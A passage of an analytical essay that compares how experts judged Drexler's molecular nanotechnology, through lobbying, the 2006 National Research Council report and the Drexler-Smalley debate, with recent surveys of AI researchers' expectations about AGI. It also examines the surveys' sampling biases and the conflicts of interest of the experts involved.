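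Drexler's supporters blamed the NanoBusiness Alliance, a trade group for companies selling nanotechnology in its ordinary sense. Its president, Mark Modzelewski, mocked them for imagining a "devious cabal". But The New Atlantis points out that another Alliance official had already admitted to a reporter that the group asked Senator John McCain's staff to remove the study. The article favours Drexler and overstates his case when it claims that nobody had sustained a scientific argument against him, but its account of the lobbying is still useful. Companies selling products such as stain-resistant trousers had a commercial reason to avoid association with self-copying robots, whether or not such robots were possible.

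### What the National Research Council found

The National Research Council, the part of the US National Academies that carries out studies for the government, gave Congress its answer in chapter 5 of *A Matter of Size* (2006). Its committee was reviewing the whole federal nanotechnology programme, and in February 2005 held a workshop on self-assembly where advocates of molecular manufacturing spoke alongside academic researchers.

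The committee quickly answered the question in the law. It distinguished materials, such as a lump of brass, from devices, such as a brass door lock with working parts, and found self-assembly feasible for making both, since manufacturers already used it to make complex membranes and simple medical sensors. The committee then chose to address a broader question, in effect restoring much of what Congress had taken out. It asked whether people could build manufacturing systems that make complex products with molecular precision.

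Self-assembly alone could not make complicated products, because it has no way to correct mistakes and the chance of at least one error grows with the number of parts. Any factory for such products would therefore need to restrict how parts move or sort out the bad ones, as living cells and ordinary factories do.

The committee also reviewed laboratory work, citing Hla's chemical reaction under a microscope tip, Lyding's removal of single hydrogen atoms, and an Australian project that had placed single phosphorus atoms in silicon. It concluded from these experiments that no fundamental physical barrier prevented people from making patterns at the scale of atoms, although a "vast gulf" separated such experiments from mass production. Chip factories were then making wires 90 nanometres wide. The committee estimated that if they halved the width every five years, they would reach atomic dimensions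 in about 40 years. Eight halvings give 0.35 nanometres, roughly the distance between atoms on a silicon surface.

On Drexler's proposals, the National Research Council committee made four findings:

1. The technical arguments use accepted scientific knowledge.
2. Evaluation was difficult because of a "lack of experimental demonstrations of many of the key underlying concepts".
3. The range of reactions, error rates, speed and energy efficiency that such systems could eventually reach "cannot be reliably predicted at this time".
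4. The best path of research towards them could not be reliably predicted either.

The first finding is a concession to Drexler and contradicts the charge that his work is pseudoscience, but it is weaker than an endorsement. A calculation based on accepted knowledge can still contain a mistake or omit something important, and the committee did not examine his proposed reactions one by one. It also noted that modelling a stable structure does not show how to build it. The third finding concerns performance, and an assembler that worked slowly and made frequent errors would be compatible with everything the committee said.

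The committee placed this kind of work outside both conventional science and conventional engineering, and suggested that it might belong to a tradition of "visionary engineering analysis". It gave two examples: Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on spaceflight, which later events confirmed, and the space elevator, a cable from the ground to orbit that would need a material nobody can yet make in the necessary lengths. Advocates tend to remember the first example, but by including both, the committee avoided implying that such analysis usually turns out to be right.

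It also said that many scientists foresaw a long-term future in which people could build nearly any stable chemical structure atom by atom or molecule by molecule, but that most nanoscale scientists and engineers believed it was too early to predict what such manufacturing systems could ultimately do. These statements are the closest thing to an official measure of acceptance. They match neither side's account, because they describe widespread interest in the goal along with widespread uncertainty about what the systems could do. The committee cited no survey for either statement, so it is unclear how many scientists held each view.

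### How each side could use the report

Advocates were pleased. On the Foresight Institute's blog, co-founder Christine Peterson called the findings "quite good compared to previous reports out of DC". She most welcomed the committee's advice to fund experiments that would link the abstract models to reality, such as "proof-of-principle" studies of the most important steps. She guessed that Peter Diamandis, who sat on both the committee and the Foresight Institute's board, had played a large part in the chapter. If so, someone with ties to advocates helped write the most favourable official assessment, although the committee's other members also approved the text.

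A sceptic could quote the same report just as accurately. Its summary, which busy readers were more likely to see, leaves out Tsiolkovsky and the statement about accepted science. In the summary, the National Research Council committee wrote that it "did not learn of verifiable results of experimentation" that would support reliable predictions about whether such systems could be used in manufacturing. Both the summary and the chapter are consistent with the view that nobody had refuted or demonstrated the nanofactory, but either side could claim an official verdict by quoting only half of that view.

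In 2007 the Foresight Institute and Battelle, a research organisation that helps run several US national laboratories, published a technology roadmap for what they called productive nanosystems. It focused mainly on steps that laboratories could take soon with DNA, proteins and microscope tips. The roadmap supplied some of the research plan that the committee had found missing, but it was not an independent judgement, since Drexler was one of its main contributors. The Department of Energy's 2015 workshop, at which he presented his light-driven protein machine, was also about what to fund. No later official review seems to have examined feasibility again in comparable detail.

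The 2006 assessment is out of date in one respect, because the central idea now has some experimental support. The Ottawa experiments of 2026 are much the kind of demonstration the committee asked for, and they gave a measured error rate of about one in 15 for each pair of carbon atoms. There are still no measurements from which to predict the speed or efficiency of a factory.

### How a funded field drew its boundary

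By the time the committee reported, most researchers with nanotechnology grants had distanced themselves from Drexler. To find out how this happened, Granqvist and Laurila interviewed 16 people and studied 52 issues of the Foresight Institute's newsletter, the records of 12 congressional hearings, and hundreds of articles in newspapers and the journal *Science*.

Granqvist and Laurila found that scientists wanted to use the word "nanotechnology" before they wanted any association with Drexler. In the late 1980s newspapers mostly used the word in Drexler's sense, and the few scientists who had heard of it thought it was science fiction. But in 1987 Britain's National Physical Laboratory offered funding for nanotechnology, which it defined as work at scales between 0.1 and 100 nanometres. Under that definition, chemists could count as nanotechnologists without changing their research. One physicist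 told Granqvist and Laurila that it was nice to have a field "so broad that failure is not an option".

Funding gave scientists a reason to adopt the word "nanotechnology". During the 1990s American spending on medical research grew quickly, while spending on physics, chemistry and engineering stagnated. A science lobbyist said in an interview that a national nanotechnology programme was a way to get Congress excited about the physical sciences. Smalley had spoken at two Foresight Institute conferences and later said that Drexler's ideas had drawn him to the subject. In 1999 he promised a hearing that nanotechnology would revolutionise industry and people's lives. President Clinton announced the programme in January 2000. A pioneering physicist admitted that researchers had resorted to "hyping way beyond Drexler" to get the programme.

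Three months later Joy warned in *Wired* that self-copying machines might destroy humanity, and the vision that had helped to raise the money began to put that funding at risk. Scientists remembered how public fear had damaged genetically modified food in Europe. In November 2000 the Stanford biophysicist Steven Block told *Science* that researchers had to separate themselves from the "lunatic fringe". Smalley published his argument about fingers the following year. The Foresight Institute received no government funding, and by 2005 it was playing down self-copying in the hope that officials would take the institute seriously.

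Scientists therefore mostly rejected Drexler's ideas before examining them. RAND had asked for an objective assessment in 1995, but the government's advisers did not publish one until 2006, several years after the funded field excluded Drexler around 2000. Jones and Moriarty did examine *Nanosystems*, but Moriarty said that few nanoscientists knew it well. The rejection may still have been correct, because people with a financial motive can be right, and the committee did find that the important demonstrations were missing. But the number of scientists who dismissed Drexler in 2000 is poor evidence about the chemistry, because many of them had probably never studied his case. Their side's best-known argument was Smalley's, which other critics of assemblers later rejected.

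Journalists made the division look sharper than it was. In *Bounding an emerging technology*, Kaplan and Radin (2011) studied how *Chemical & Engineering News* came to publish the exchange between Drexler and Smalley. They class the magazine as "para-scientific" media, which have close ties to scientific journals but are also written for other audiences. They argue that such publications reduced a complicated set of uncertainties to two opposed views because controversy attracts readers, and that the result influenced policy and research. The exchange did not show readers that a physicist could think Smalley's argument was bad and still think the nanofactory was impractical, as Jones did.

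The philosopher Bueno, in *The Drexler-Smalley Debate on Nanotechnology*, attributes the stalemate to the two men's different standards for what is possible. Drexler, an engineer, counted a design as possible if it broke no known physical law, while Smalley, a chemist, wanted effects that somebody could produce and control in a laboratory. Neither could prove his point without assuming his own standard. Bueno looks for common ground in instruments, since both men agreed that nobody could build an assembler without suitable microscopes and other tools. He infers that Smalley was justified in asking for detectable results before anyone called assemblers possible. This inference is doubtful, because Drexler could agree that people need instruments to build a machine and still deny that they need them to work out whether the laws of physics permit it. Bueno's argument is stronger if "possible"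 means that somebody knows a way to build an assembler.

In a brief note in his article, Bueno observes that most chemists will side with Smalley because they already share his methods and values. If he is right, the judgements of chemists who agree with Smalley are not independent of one another, and neither are those of computer scientists who agree with Drexler.

It is also unclear who the relevant experts are. Mody (2004), in *Small, but Determined*, describes nanotechnology as "a community of communities", including surface scientists, molecular biologists, electrical engineers and chemists, who do not claim that their kinds of expertise are interchangeable. Jones (2011), in *What has nanotechnology taught us about contemporary technoscience?*, argues that it is a mistake to regard it as a new scientific field. A poll of "nanotechnologists" would therefore mostly survey people who have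 never tried to form a bond by mechanical positioning. Nobody seems to have polled the few hundred physicists and chemists who work with microscope tips on clean surfaces, who would be better judges of mechanosynthesis, although few of them would be experts on factories.

### What AI researchers expect

AI researchers, by contrast, regularly answer surveys about AGI. The most widely reported recent survey accompanied a 2025 study of the future of AI research by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scientific society in the field. A panel of 24 experienced researchers worked on the study from summer 2024 to spring 2025, and another 475 people answered questions. TechSpot reported that 76 per cent of these respondents thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that adding more computing power and data to current AI models would lead to AGI.

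This is scepticism about one route to AGI, not about AGI itself. A researcher certain that AGI would arrive by 2035 could have answered "very unlikely" because she expected somebody to find a better method. The question has also become harder to interpret. Since early 2025 companies have enlarged their models, but also trained them to reason at length and given them ways to manage their own memory. Whether that is still the same approach is a matter of opinion, so later progress does not clearly confirm or refute the view of the 76 per cent.

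Respondents were also asked to choose a priority, and *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* notes that 77 per cent preferred designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit to pursuing AGI directly. That is a judgement about what researchers should do, and someone who thought AGI was very close might have had the strongest reason to make it.

Other surveys ask experts when they expect AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, regularly surveys a panel of experts on AI. In results from June 2026, the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median expert expected it in 2050. To count as AGI, a system would have to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

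The second figure, 2050, applies only if agreement comes before 2100. For someone who holds both median views, the chance of agreement by 2050 is therefore 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 per cent, and it reaches 50 per cent only at some later date.

This survey also uses expert agreement as the test for AGI. This is practical because anyone can count votes, even if a definition of AGI may never settle an argument. However, the remaining 20 per cent covers both the possibility that nobody builds AGI this century and the possibility that somebody does but the panel cannot agree that it has happened. The second is plausible given the disputes over Astra. Agreement can also lag behind the facts. In January 1906, a panel of aviation experts might well have voted that nobody had flown a full circle, although Wilbur Wright had done so more than a year earlier.

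The wording of a question can matter more than the choice of experts. In 2023, AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, asked 2,778 of them when machines would outperform people. When the question was when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, the combined forecast gave an even chance by 2047. When it was when machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply, the date was 2116. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so the two dates should be close, yet they were 69 years apart. People who forecast this inconsistently probably do not have a detailed model of how AGI will arrive.

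Surveys also go out of date quickly. AI Impacts published its latest one in September 2026, but the researchers had answered it in December 2024, before most of the systems that people now argue about existed. The results therefore can't show whether those systems changed anyone's mind.

All these surveys measure what respondents expect. Someone can give AGI a 95 per cent chance by 2040 and still hold that nobody has demonstrated any part of it. The results do rebut the accusation that only enthusiasts take AGI seriously, because a panel that gives it an 80 per cent chance this century is taking it seriously. They don't support the claim that AGI already exists, since experts who believed that in the spring of 2026 would have had little reason to name 2050.

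### Who answers, and what they stand to gain

About two-thirds of respondents to the AAAI survey were academics, and 53 per cent were in North America, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. Van der Weij puts the share from companies at 19 per cent. AIhub, an AI research news site, describes the answers as community feedback, which suggests that the organisers did not sample the profession at random.

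With 475 answers, the margin of error from chance alone is about 4 percentage points. Non-response is a bigger problem. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, about 15 per cent of those contacted replied. At that response rate, if 76 per cent of respondents are sceptical, the share among everyone invited could in principle be anything from 11 to 96 per cent. The real figure is unlikely to be near either end, but busy researchers at the leading companies may well be less willing to fill in a questionnaire, and some may not be free to discuss their work.

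Company researchers may know things that academics don't, because they have used systems that outsiders haven't seen. But many also own shares in their employers, and those shares are worth more if investors believe that AGI is near. The sceptical majority in the AAAI survey does not depend on their answers. Even if every corporate respondent was a sceptic, about 70 per cent of the others must have been sceptics too, assuming everyone answered the question.

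Academics also have interests. Few universities can afford to train the largest models, so a professor whose research follows a different approach stands to gain if scaling fails. The physicists and chemists who redefined nanotechnology had a similar stake in what counted as their field. A survey could partly address these conflicts by reporting company and university researchers' answers separately and asking both groups about their shareholdings and grants.

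Opinions that go against a person's interests or earlier position deserve more weight. Moriarty had criticised Drexler for years, so his statement that atom-by-atom manufacturing was probably feasible for a few materials is better evidence than the same statement from the Foresight Institute. Similarly, Marcus was more persuasive when he conceded that Astra might be a genuine advance than Huang, whose company sells the chips such models run on. A survey that reports only a median weights every respondent's opinion equally.
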